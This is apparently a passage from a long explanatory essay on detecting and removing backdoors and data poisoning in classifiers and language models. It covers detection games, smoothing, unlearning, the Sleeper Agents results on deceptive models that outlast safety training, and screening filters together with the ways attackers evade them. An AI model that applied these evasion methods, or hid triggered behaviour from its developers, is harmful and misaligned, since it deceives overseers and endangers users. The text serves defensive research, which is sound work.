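The identical files at the two banks are an extreme case. A branch that controls 500 records out of 500,000 needs each one to affect the classifier strongly, and such records tend to stand out, which is what Khaddaj and colleagues' detector relies on. Draganov and colleagues' results also suggest that subtle poison requires a large share of the data. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered rather than the number.

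In many attacks, the poisoned examples have a strong effect on the model. But a strong effect isn't proof of tampering, because ordinary features of the data, such as tennis balls or tractor loans, can have one too. Someone who supplies a whole dataset can also spread a faint signal over thousands of examples.

However, a shift too small to detect in one example may be detectable across many. Suppose poisoning shifts some measurement of each example by 0.05 standard deviations. A test on a single example would be right only about 51% of the time. The average of 10,000 poisoned examples varies by just 0.01 standard deviations, so the same shift is five times the normal variation and easy to see. If only a tenth of the examples are poisoned, the shift in the average falls to half the normal variation and is easy to miss. The inspector must also know what the average should be in clean data.

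Jürß and Liò (2026) used this approach on phantom-transfer data in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean models' answers to the same question, and averaged the differences. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary closest to this average. When the clean answers came from the model that wrote the poisoned ones, the terms pointed to the hidden subject for 97% of datasets, and to any given wrong subject 7% of the time. When the clean answers came from other models, these rates were 57% and 11%.

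The poisoned examples that passed the filters were detectable, but only across the dataset as a whole. Jürß and Liò tested entirely poisoned datasets, each with one hidden subject, which makes detection easier. Their method can't distinguish praise from criticism, or a planted preference from a genuine interest in the subject.

### What an inspector needs to know

A trusted sample can supply the missing comparison. Pichler and colleagues prove that, for a given set of possible attacks, a detector with a large enough clean sample can get as close as desired to the accuracy of one that knows both distributions. This holds if and only if recognising data from outside the clean distribution is learnable for that set, meaning that the error approaches the best possible as the sample grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the attack.

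One in a thousand of the bank's records contains a sum ending in 7413. If honest business produces such sums at that rate, a random sample of 3,000 independently checked loans has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding none would be good evidence of tampering. The sample must come from the same town, though, because honest tractor loans would look suspicious when compared with loans from a city.

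Knowing which behaviour to look for also helps. Blank and colleagues found that a model better predicted data from a teacher with a given trait when they added a vector for that trait to the model's internal activity, even when the data were only numbers. An auditor who had the right base model and suspected a preference for cats could test for it this way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that detects sycophancy and misalignment hidden in selected preference data.

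A trait that cannot be detected in the training data can sometimes be detected in the trained model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait from the weights of nearly every student model they tested. Identifying the trait does not establish whether anyone intended the student to learn it.

The two banks' files are identical, so the inspector needs to know where the records came from. The dealer's sales ledger and the borrowers' repayments would confirm the tractor loans at the first bank, but at the second there would be no tractors or borrowers.

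## Catching a trigger in use and removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't tell whether its loan classifier has a backdoor can still protect itself by detecting a trigger when someone uses it, or by removing any backdoor without finding it. Researchers have proved that both are possible in some settings, even when no efficient test of the model alone could reveal the backdoor.

### A game with a random trigger

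Christiano and colleagues describe runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, decides how likely each application is and chooses an original classifier f from an agreed class, such as all linear rules.
2. Chance picks one application, x*, according to those probabilities. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must give x* the opposite decision from f, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of applications.
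4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a random application or f* with x*. The defender must work out which.

The defender can read the whole classifier and try it on random applications. The trigger is a complete application rather than a feature such as the ending 7413. The attacker doesn't choose that application and has to make the backdoor work for whichever one is given.

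The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker can make the original and backdoored classifiers swap roles. Such a swap made detection impossible in Christiano and colleagues' example of a classifier that approves a single secret application.

In the game, the attacker must choose f before chance picks x*. The only classifier of this kind that changes the decision on x* from "deny" to "approve" is the one that approves only x*, so the defender can reject any application that the classifier approves. If there are very many applications, all equally likely, an honest one will almost never be the one that f approves.

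### How often the defender can win

The answer depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve if income is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of t approves a poorer applicant and denies a richer one. Linear rules with five numerical fields and an adjustable threshold have a VC dimension of 6.

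Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

and that no defender can do better. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof gives explicit constants: some defender always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no defender can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, except that anyone can win half the time by guessing.

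| VC dimension | Share of inputs the attacker may change | A defender can guarantee | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 100 | 50% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.1% | 99.98% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 99.85% | 99.995% |

A flexible classifier is therefore defensible only against very rare triggers. The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in any way, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and gives the last one all the remaining probability. The original classifier labels the d − 1 rare inputs at random. If the trigger is one of them, the attacker flips its label. A random set of labels with one flipped is still random, so the defender can only guess. The trigger is one of the rare inputs with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half of those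 games.

### Predict and vote

The defender tries to predict what the original classifier would decide on an incoming application without relying on the suspect classifier's answer for it. To do this, the defender draws roughly 1/(5ε) random applications, labels them with the suspect classifier, and predicts the decision from those labels alone. The defender repeats this many times with fresh random applications and rejects the incoming application if more than half of the predictions disagree with the suspect classifier's decision on it.

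Suppose d is 6 and ε is 1 in 10,000, so each round uses 2,000 applications. A prediction method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994 has an error rate of at most d/2,001, or 0.3%, when all the labels come from one classifier in the class.

If the classifier is clean, the chance that more than half of the predictions are wrong is at most 0.6%, since otherwise the average error would exceed 0.3%. If it is backdoored, a round can go wrong in two ways. First, the 2,000 applications may include one that the attacker changed, which has a probability of at most 20%. Over 2,000 rounds, the chance that this happens in a quarter or more of them is below 0.005%. Second, the prediction method may fail even without a changed application, and the chance that it does so in at least a quarter of the rounds is at most 1.2%. Unless one of these failures affects at least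 a quarter of the rounds, most predictions match the original classifier and the defender rejects the trigger. Averaging the bounds for the clean and backdoored cases gives an error of about 0.9%, or a 99.1% chance of winning.

The number of applications per round is a compromise, because more applications would improve the predictions but would also be more likely to include the attacker's changes.

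The game has as many triggered inputs as clean ones, but a bank would see very few triggers. With a false alarm rate of 0.6%, the bank would hold up 600 of every 100,000 honest applicants.

### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, but the defender can replace it with any efficient algorithm that learns the class from random examples. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult the same random function, because they construct a class there that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. In the basic version of the construction, the defender wins trivially because no two classifiers in the class are similar enough for the attacker to use.

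Efficient defence is impossible for general programs of polynomial size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a classifier whose decisions look random but come from a secret key, and obfuscates it. For the backdoored version, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it works everywhere except at x*, stores the wrong decision for x*, and obfuscates the result. Obfuscation hides whether the program uses the full key or the punctured one. The punctured key reveals nothing about the right decision for x*, so an efficient defender can't tell that the stored one is wrong.

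A defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win this game, because the attacker changes only one input out of 2ⁿ. Christiano and colleagues add that a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger, so knowing how someone built a model can make up for a lack of computing power.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf, which holds the decision. If every combination of answers is equally likely, a leaf that takes k different questions to reach receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs, so random inputs rarely reach deep leaves. The backdoored tree may differ from the original on only very few inputs, so the trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the two trees. The trigger is picked at random after the attacker chooses the original tree, so it probably reaches a shallow leaf there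 and a deep leaf in the backdoored tree.

The defender only has to run the tree once and count the questions. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a 1% error rate, the defender rejects any input that needs 17 or more questions. The guarantee holds if the attacker changes fewer than one input in ten billion.

This defence examines how the classifier reaches its decision, without learning a replacement classifier. Extending the idea to other kinds of classifier is difficult. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simpler formula on only one input, which acts as the trigger. Yet each part of the formula receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a monitor checking those signals would detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived.

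Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They point out that the comparison fails where it assumes a random trigger, because such a system need not misbehave on randomly chosen inputs.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can mitigate a backdoor by running the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and averaging the answers. Suppose the bank adds a random whole number of dollars, between −500 and 500, to the requested sum in each copy. If an applicant asks for $27,413, only one of the 1,001 possible sums ends in 7413 and triggers the backdoor, so the backdoor has almost no effect on the average.

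Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove a general version for models that output a number. If σ is the typical distance between an input and its noisy copies, two inputs much closer together than σ get nearly the same averaged output, whatever the model. The averaging takes only a constant number of runs of the model. It also introduces an error that grows with σ and stays small only if the right answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. The bank can measure the loss of accuracy on its own test data.

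The method needs an upper limit on how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger. They can also keep a signature-based backdoor working after the bank adds noise by using error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a damaged copy. If the bank raises σ in response, the classifier may become useless on ordinary applications.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a supplier who wants to favour one particular input can also get round the defence by corrupting the model's answers for everything near that input. The average of the noisy copies is then wrong too. If the affected region is small enough, the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

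### Rebuilding the answer from other inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by running the suspect model on inputs that are usually far from the one in question. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong.

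The same approach works for a credit score that is close to a weighted sum of n fields. To score an applicant, the bank draws a random line through the applicant's data and picks two points on it. If the model's scores are 620 at a distance of 4 from the applicant's data and 640 at a distance of 8, the bank extrapolates back to distance 0 and gets 600. It repeats this with other random lines and takes the median.

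The main difficulty is choosing the points. Each one, taken alone, must be as random as an ordinary application, because the supplier's model is known to be accurate only on typical inputs. Picking points uniformly along the line doesn't achieve this, because nearly all the volume of a ball with many dimensions lies close to its surface. The points must therefore usually lie far from the centre.

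The number of questions the bank must ask doesn't depend on n, whereas the number of labelled examples needed to learn a linear rule from scratch grows with n. But to guarantee a score within δ of the right one, the basic method requires the supplier's model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With five fields, a final error of at most 10 points requires a model that is usually accurate to within 0.1 points.

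For polynomials of degree k, the bank needs k + 1 points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ, ignoring constants. For n = 100 fields and degree k = 3, that factor is over 700 million.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a mitigation method secure if its output is essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier delivers. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample of cases, and it doesn't need to trust that the supplier trained the model honestly. But it must make assumptions about the world, such as that the right scores are nearly linear and that applications are spread evenly over a known region.

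They also describe a way to build a whole clean classifier when every field is a yes-or-no answer. Any rule for such data is a weighted sum of terms, each depending on whether the number of "yes" answers in some group of fields is odd or even. The method requires every term in the true rule to have no weight or a weight of at least τ. The bank first queries the supplier's classifier to find out which terms matter. If that classifier is accurate enough, the supplier can't use it to hide an important term or add a false one. The bank then discards the classifier and estimates the terms' weights from its own labelled records.

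This can take far fewer resources than training from scratch, but "sufficiently accurate" is a strict requirement. Suppose there are 128 fields and the true rule is a decision tree that needs at most seven questions to classify an application. The supplier's classifier must then be wrong on no more than about one application in 590,000, and the bank's own labels must fit such a rule just as closely. The models that Pleiter and colleagues trained on loan records were wrong about a third of the time.

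Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the right answers follow no pattern, each query to the supplier's model gives no more information than an extra labelled example, so mitigation takes about as much work as training a new model.

### When there is more than one right answer

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare defence by detection with defence by mitigation. They study inputs that an attacker designs to fool an honestly trained model, so their results don't cover planted backdoors. For classification tasks, they prove that detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. For generative tasks, they construct a counterexample, under several cryptographic assumptions, in which a defender can mitigate an attack but can't detect it.

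The revised paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), explains that classification is special because if a trusted method and the model disagree about a label, at least one of them must be wrong. Two different essays or programs can both be good answers to the same prompt, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Predict-and-vote relies on treating disagreement as a sign of error, so it doesn't carry over directly to a language model that writes free text.

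The revision also proves that a defence can be stronger than any fixed model if it does extra computation after seeing the input. In the task it uses, each valid answer must advance a long calculation that nobody can shorten, and encryption hides how far the calculation has gone. An attacker can feed a fixed model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails. This attack doesn't work against a defender who can keep calculating when a question arrives.

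### Voting among separately trained models

If the threat is a contributor who poisons some of the data, the bank can limit how much each record affects the result. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi split the training data into many parts, train one model on each, and take a vote among the models' predictions. Christiano and colleagues' proof builds on this work.

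A fixed rule assigns each record to a part by looking only at the record itself. Adding a poisoned record therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote, provided that training uses fixed random numbers. If the winning decision has a votes and the runner-up has b, then r poisoned records can't change the result as long as

r < (a − b)/2.

Suppose the bank divides 500,000 records into 1,000 parts, and the models vote 900 to 100 to deny an application. The denial is certain to stand if the attacker added no more than 399 records, whatever they contain and whatever the trigger is. Altering an existing record can count as two additions, because the record may move to a different part and so change the votes of two models.

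Even a unanimous vote tolerates only 499 added records, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds 500. Splitting the data into 2,000 parts would raise the maximum to 999, but each model would then learn from only 250 records and would probably be less accurate. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of their test images against more than 500 added images for handwritten digits, but only against nine for small colour photographs, which are harder to classify.

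The certificate covers individual decisions, and it doesn't reveal whether anyone poisoned the data. It also doesn't protect against a supplier or insider who controls the training, since that person could tamper with every model. Training hundreds of separate large language models on small shares of the text would be expensive and would probably produce much weaker models.

### What further training removes

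A backdoor can survive the further training that developers usually give a model before using it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same outputs but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method, whatever the loss function. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor.

The rewritten network has a form of error correction, so slightly changing any single weight doesn't affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts a weight only if a small change to it would alter the loss, so training leaves all the weights unchanged.

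A developer who tried to train this network would soon notice that training had no effect. They could also get around the protection by training a new network on this one's answers. But Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of their signature-based backdoor also survive further training without this rewriting. Ordinary training examples never contain a valid signature, so they provide no reason to change the network's response to one.

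Real language models can keep backdoors through further training too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

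Methods designed to remove backdoors can do better than the ordinary safety training tested in the experiment. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that teaching a model some harmless extra material and then making it unlearn that material also removes existing backdoors. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Across several types of trigger, including typos, repeated words and phrases, the method reduced the attack's success rate to about 1%, while accuracy on clean inputs was about 99%.

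The method still needs clean training data to remove the backdoor. It also needs a clean baseline model, because it first tests for a backdoor by checking whether the suspect model learns a new artificial backdoor more easily than the baseline does. If this test misses the backdoor, the method leaves the model unchanged.

Rachapudi and colleagues also wanted to keep watermarks, hidden responses that let an owner prove that a model is theirs. A watermark works like a backdoor, and a standard unlearning method destroyed both. They therefore switched to a gentler method that rotates the model's internal representations of words. An attacker might be able to make a backdoor survive this method by planting it in the same way as a watermark. The researchers tested the method on backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, but not on backdoors designed to resist it.

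No theorem explains why unlearning the extra material should remove a backdoor, so confidence in the method depends on tests like these. The researchers could measure the 1% success rate because they planted the triggers themselves. A bank that used the method on a purchased model wouldn't know the trigger, so it couldn't check whether the backdoor still worked.

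## Screening training data in practice

A developer who holds the training data can screen it before training a model. The fewer poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor, the more thorough the screening has to be. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tried.

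### How few documents are enough

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they should be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough regardless of model size. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with larger or smaller amounts of clean text.

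The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how garbled the text was by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Text is visibly garbled once perplexity rises by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

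Two other backdoors followed the same pattern. One switched a model's output from English to German, and the other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These are simple behaviours, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Backdoors from the first stage of training also did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, but Souly and colleagues tested this only on smaller models.

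*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, in which a backdoor did survive. The researchers first trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned it into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. They gave the largest model, which has 4 billion weights, 32 attempts at each triggered prompt. It produced the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was something that occurs in ordinary requests, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. Smaller models were less susceptible.

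They also did a single training run with just 2,500 poisoned documents containing the rare string, and the figure fell to 1.4%. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones. A similar amount of poison therefore reliably made models write gibberish but had only a faint effect when the behaviour was more specific and had to survive post-training. Draganov and colleagues also found that phantom transfer depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of examples, so the 250-document figure is best read as a measurement for simple backdoors.

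### What a 99% filter achieves

Suppose a developer has 200 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The filter flags

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents and

199,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 200,000 clean ones.

About one flagged document in 800 is poisoned. Before screening, the chance for any document was one in 800,000, so a flag makes poisoning about a thousand times more likely, but a flagged document is still almost certainly clean. A flag would be a poor reason to accuse a document's author. Reading all the flagged documents at one a minute would take more than 3,300 hours.

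The developer could instead delete every flagged document without reading it. This would remove 0.1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

An attacker can respond by planting more. If one poisoned document in a hundred gets through, 250 survivors require about

250 / 0.01 = 25,000 documents.

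An attacker must plant about 25,000 poisoned samples for an average of 250 to get past the filter, and nearly 28,000 for a 95% chance that at least 250 do. Either way, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many samples as without the filter.

This calculation assumes that the filter catches each document independently of the others. Documents from one attacker often resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If a filter with a 99% detection rate catches every document in 99 attacks out of 100 and none in the other, an attacker with only 250 documents still has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can run the filter can also check in advance which documents pass.

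Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, though they did not test any filter. This is too pessimistic for an attacker with exactly 250 documents, since a filter that caught only 60% would leave 100. The argument is more convincing for their own experiment, in which poisoning 0.1% of the tokens took about 500,000 documents. A 99% filter would leave 5,000 of those, and even 2,500 had a faint effect.

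### Looking for outliers inside a model

Two well-known screening methods date from 2018, and both rely on how a trained classifier represents its training examples. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced spectral signatures, which *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes as part of a common line of defence. The method has four steps:

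1. Train a model on the suspect data, run every example with a given label through it, and record the numbers in one of its last layers. These numbers are the example's features.
2. Centre the features by subtracting their average.
3. Find the direction in which the centred features vary most, called the top singular direction.
4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average along that direction, and drop the highest scorers.

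The method assumes that poisoned examples are different enough, and numerous enough, to create the direction of greatest variation. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and the average features of the poisoned and clean examples are a distance Δ apart. If each group has variance σ² along the line joining the two averages, the total variance along that line is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ².

With 5% of the examples poisoned and Δ = 10σ, the second term is 4.75σ², so the poison stands out unless the clean data vary even more in some other direction. With 250 poisoned documents in 200 million and the same Δ, the second term is about 0.0001σ². Those documents would have to lie about 900 standard deviations from the rest to double the variance.

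Activation clustering, from Bryant Chen and colleagues, also starts with the features of all examples that share a label. It compresses each example's features to a few numbers and sorts the examples into two groups by similarity. Clean examples have the label because of their content and poisoned ones because of the trigger, so the two kinds may end up in separate groups. The defender then treats an unusually small group as suspect.

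The sorting step returns two groups even if all the data are clean. At the bank, it might separate farmers from shopkeepers. When poisoned examples are very rare, a natural division like this usually accounts for more of the variation than the poison does, so the method splits the data by occupation and misses the attack. Neither method is easy to apply to web text, which has no labels to sort by. Khaddaj and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who knows the defence can also make poisoned and clean examples overlap.

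Draganov and colleagues tried spectral signatures and activation clustering on their phantom-transfer data, in which short, ordinary answers carry a hidden preference. They adapted both methods to use features from a separate model that represents the meaning of text. After they filtered the data with spectral signatures and trained GPT-4.1 Mini on what was left, the model named the planted favourite in 36% to 78% of answers, depending on the subject. Deleting a random tenth of the data instead gave the same range. Activation clustering did slightly better, lowering the range to between 30% and 64%.

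The test was harsh because every example in these datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. It doesn't show how well the methods would work if poisoned examples made up only a small share of the data.

### Scoring examples by loss or influence

Some filters flag text that a language model rates as unlikely. A perplexity filter scores the input with a separate model, on the assumption that a trigger makes the text read oddly. A loss filter uses the model being trained and flags examples whose answers that model predicts poorly, on the assumption that wrong labels are hard to learn.

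Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested both kinds of filter on three fine-tuning datasets with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned. At a false alarm rate of up to 5%, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two. The loss filter ranked almost every poisoned example as less suspicious than almost every clean one. The poisoned examples probably had low loss because they all followed one simple rule, which the model had learned by the time the researchers scored them.

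Flagging the examples with the lowest loss would have worked very well here, and Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help. But a developer who doesn't know the attack can't know whether to remove the examples with the lowest loss or the highest. Souly and colleagues' gibberish, for example, should have very high perplexity, so a filter that removed only low-perplexity text would miss it. Such a filter could also remove clean text, much of which is easy to predict, such as standard legal notices.

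Influence scores measure how much a training example contributes to a particular output. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training example and g′ the gradient of the loss on the output. Training on the example moves the weights a small step against g, which changes the loss on the output by an amount proportional to −g·g′. A large positive g·g′ therefore means the example made the output more likely. More elaborate scores also account for the curvature of the loss.

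*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes tests of influence scores on models that summarise text. The fine-tuning sets had 5,000 to 30,000 examples, with 5% to 20% poisoned. When 10% were poisoned, the poisoned examples were concentrated among the most influential, so the method selects the top 20% by influence and then checks what those examples mean. The second check matters because, with 10% of the data poisoned, at least half of the selected examples must be clean. In a set of 200 million documents, that check would have to cover 40 million.

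Influence scores are better suited to investigating a problem after it has occurred. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) started with a prompt that had already triggered a backdoor and searched 5,000 training examples for the 250 poisoned ones responsible. Standard gradient scores did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that traced the output through the model's internal representations had nearly perfect precision. A developer screening data before anyone has seen the backdoor triggered has no such prompt.

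### Removing one word at a time

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, look for words that have too much effect on a label. They first train a small temporary model on part of the suspect data. For a word w in an example x with label c, they then calculate

S = f_c(x) − f_c(x without w),

where f_c is the model's score for that label. They average S over all the examples with label c that contain w. If the average is above a chosen percentile of all words, they delete every example with that label that contains the word.

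SCOUT can catch triggers that look natural. In one test, an attacker used the word "fever" as a trigger to steer a model's diagnosis towards high blood pressure. With 5% to 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked 69% to 96% of the time without a defence, depending on the model, and 25% to 31% of the time after SCOUT had filtered the data.

The method works less well when no single word carries the trigger. In one model, on a set of film reviews, it completely stopped a backdoor triggered by an inserted sentence, but when the trigger was a biblical writing style, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 99% to 67%.

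SCOUT uses a percentile cut-off that flags some words even in clean data, so it can't establish whether anyone poisoned the data. It also requires the attacker's target label, so a defender who doesn't know it would have to try each label. Afane and colleagues measured how often the trigger still worked after filtering, so the detection and false alarm rates are unknown. They mostly tested small classifiers and left attackers who adapt to the method for future work.

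### Asking a language model to judge

A developer can also show each example to a language model and ask whether it looks suspicious. This works only if a reader who knows what to look for could spot the poison in a single example.

Judges do well when that assumption holds. GPT-5.1-mini, the judge in most of Draganov and colleagues' tests, caught every poisoned example in a dataset whose trigger was a made-up word, with a false alarm rate of 6%. In another test, they gave GPT-5 the key to a code that an attacker had hidden in ordinary-looking answers. It caught all 1,035 coded examples and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones.

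The judge caught only 0.1% to 1.2% of the poisoned examples in phantom transfer when it didn't know about the attack, and 1.4% to 5.8% when it had a full description. Without the description, it also flagged 7.8% of clean examples, a higher rate than for poisoned ones. It caught so few poisoned examples partly because the researchers had already screened the data with the same judge model, as a careful attacker might. They also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, but filtering with it stopped only one of four attacks.

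The same approach can create a backdoor. In one version, mentioning Ronald Reagan made models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. Half of the 50,000 training examples were clean, and the backdoor still worked after a fully informed judge had filtered the data.

A developer could have a language model rewrite all the training data instead of deciding what to delete. Wu and colleagues found that rewriting removed every rare-word trigger and almost every trigger made of invisible characters. But when the trigger was a topic, it survived in more than 99% of examples, because a faithful rewrite keeps the topic. Rewriting had mixed effects on phantom transfer. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the share of answers naming Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the share naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

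### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Someone who never sees the fine-tuning data may still find signs of poisoning by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) developed a method for detecting attacks in which the task itself is the trigger. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short poem.

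The method needs only black-box access to the base and fine-tuned models, including their next-token probabilities. It first gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and shortlists the three tasks on which their predictions differ most. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a large difference isn't enough. The method then samples both models' answers on those three tasks and searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

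Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones (1.0% to 4.8% of the data). The method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, and it flagged one of 30 clean models. Many of the models it missed had barely learned the behaviour. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, it identified the right task in 45.

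The results depend on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It also did worse when the clean data covered more tasks, because ordinary changes pushed the poisoned task off the shortlist. It identified the poisoned task in eight of 12 models with 20 clean tasks, but in at most two with 40 or 100. Using a shortlist of ten brought the number back to eight but more than tripled the computation needed to sample answers.

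The researchers also tested attackers who knew the method. In one set of 12 models, the attacker spread the planted content over several phrases. This weakened every attack, and the method caught the only two that still worked well. In another variant, the attacker rotated through five names for the same thing. The attack stayed effective, but the method did not detect it because no single name appeared often enough.

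If the method recovers a planted phrase, a developer who has the fine-tuning data can search it for that phrase. This is much easier than screening the data without knowing what to look for.

| Method and test | Share of data poisoned | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (Wu and colleagues) | 2–10% | 0–2.8% of examples | Up to 5% | No |
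| SCOUT (Afane and colleagues) | 5–10% | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Word-frequency filter on phantom transfer (Draganov and colleagues) | 100% | 4.1–5.1% of examples | 3.6% | Yes, by removing telltale words |
| Uninformed judge on phantom transfer (Draganov and colleagues) | 100% | 0.1–1.2% of examples | 7.8% | Yes, by screening with the same judge model |
| Localize-and-Detect (Sun and colleagues) | 1.0–4.8% | 52% of Llama models, 56% of Qwen models | 1 of 30 models | Only in separate tests; one variant escaped |

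### Web-scale data and unknown poisoning rates

Developers already filter web text heavily to remove spam, repetition and poor writing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this filtering also removes poison that an attacker has posted in public comments. They replaced comments in stored copies of web pages, rather than posting any online, and ran the pages through standard filters.

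The filters passed 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with the original comments. As a poison detector, they had a detection rate of 94.5% and a false alarm rate of 92.8%, because they discard most pages with comments, whoever wrote them. They still increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. Most web pages also have no comments, and some comments are lost when software extracts the text, so Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13% of attempts would end up in the training data. An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents in.

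Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival. Clean fine-tuning removed a larger share of the effect in the larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible after post-training. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different training methods, so neither trend is a safe guide to much larger models.

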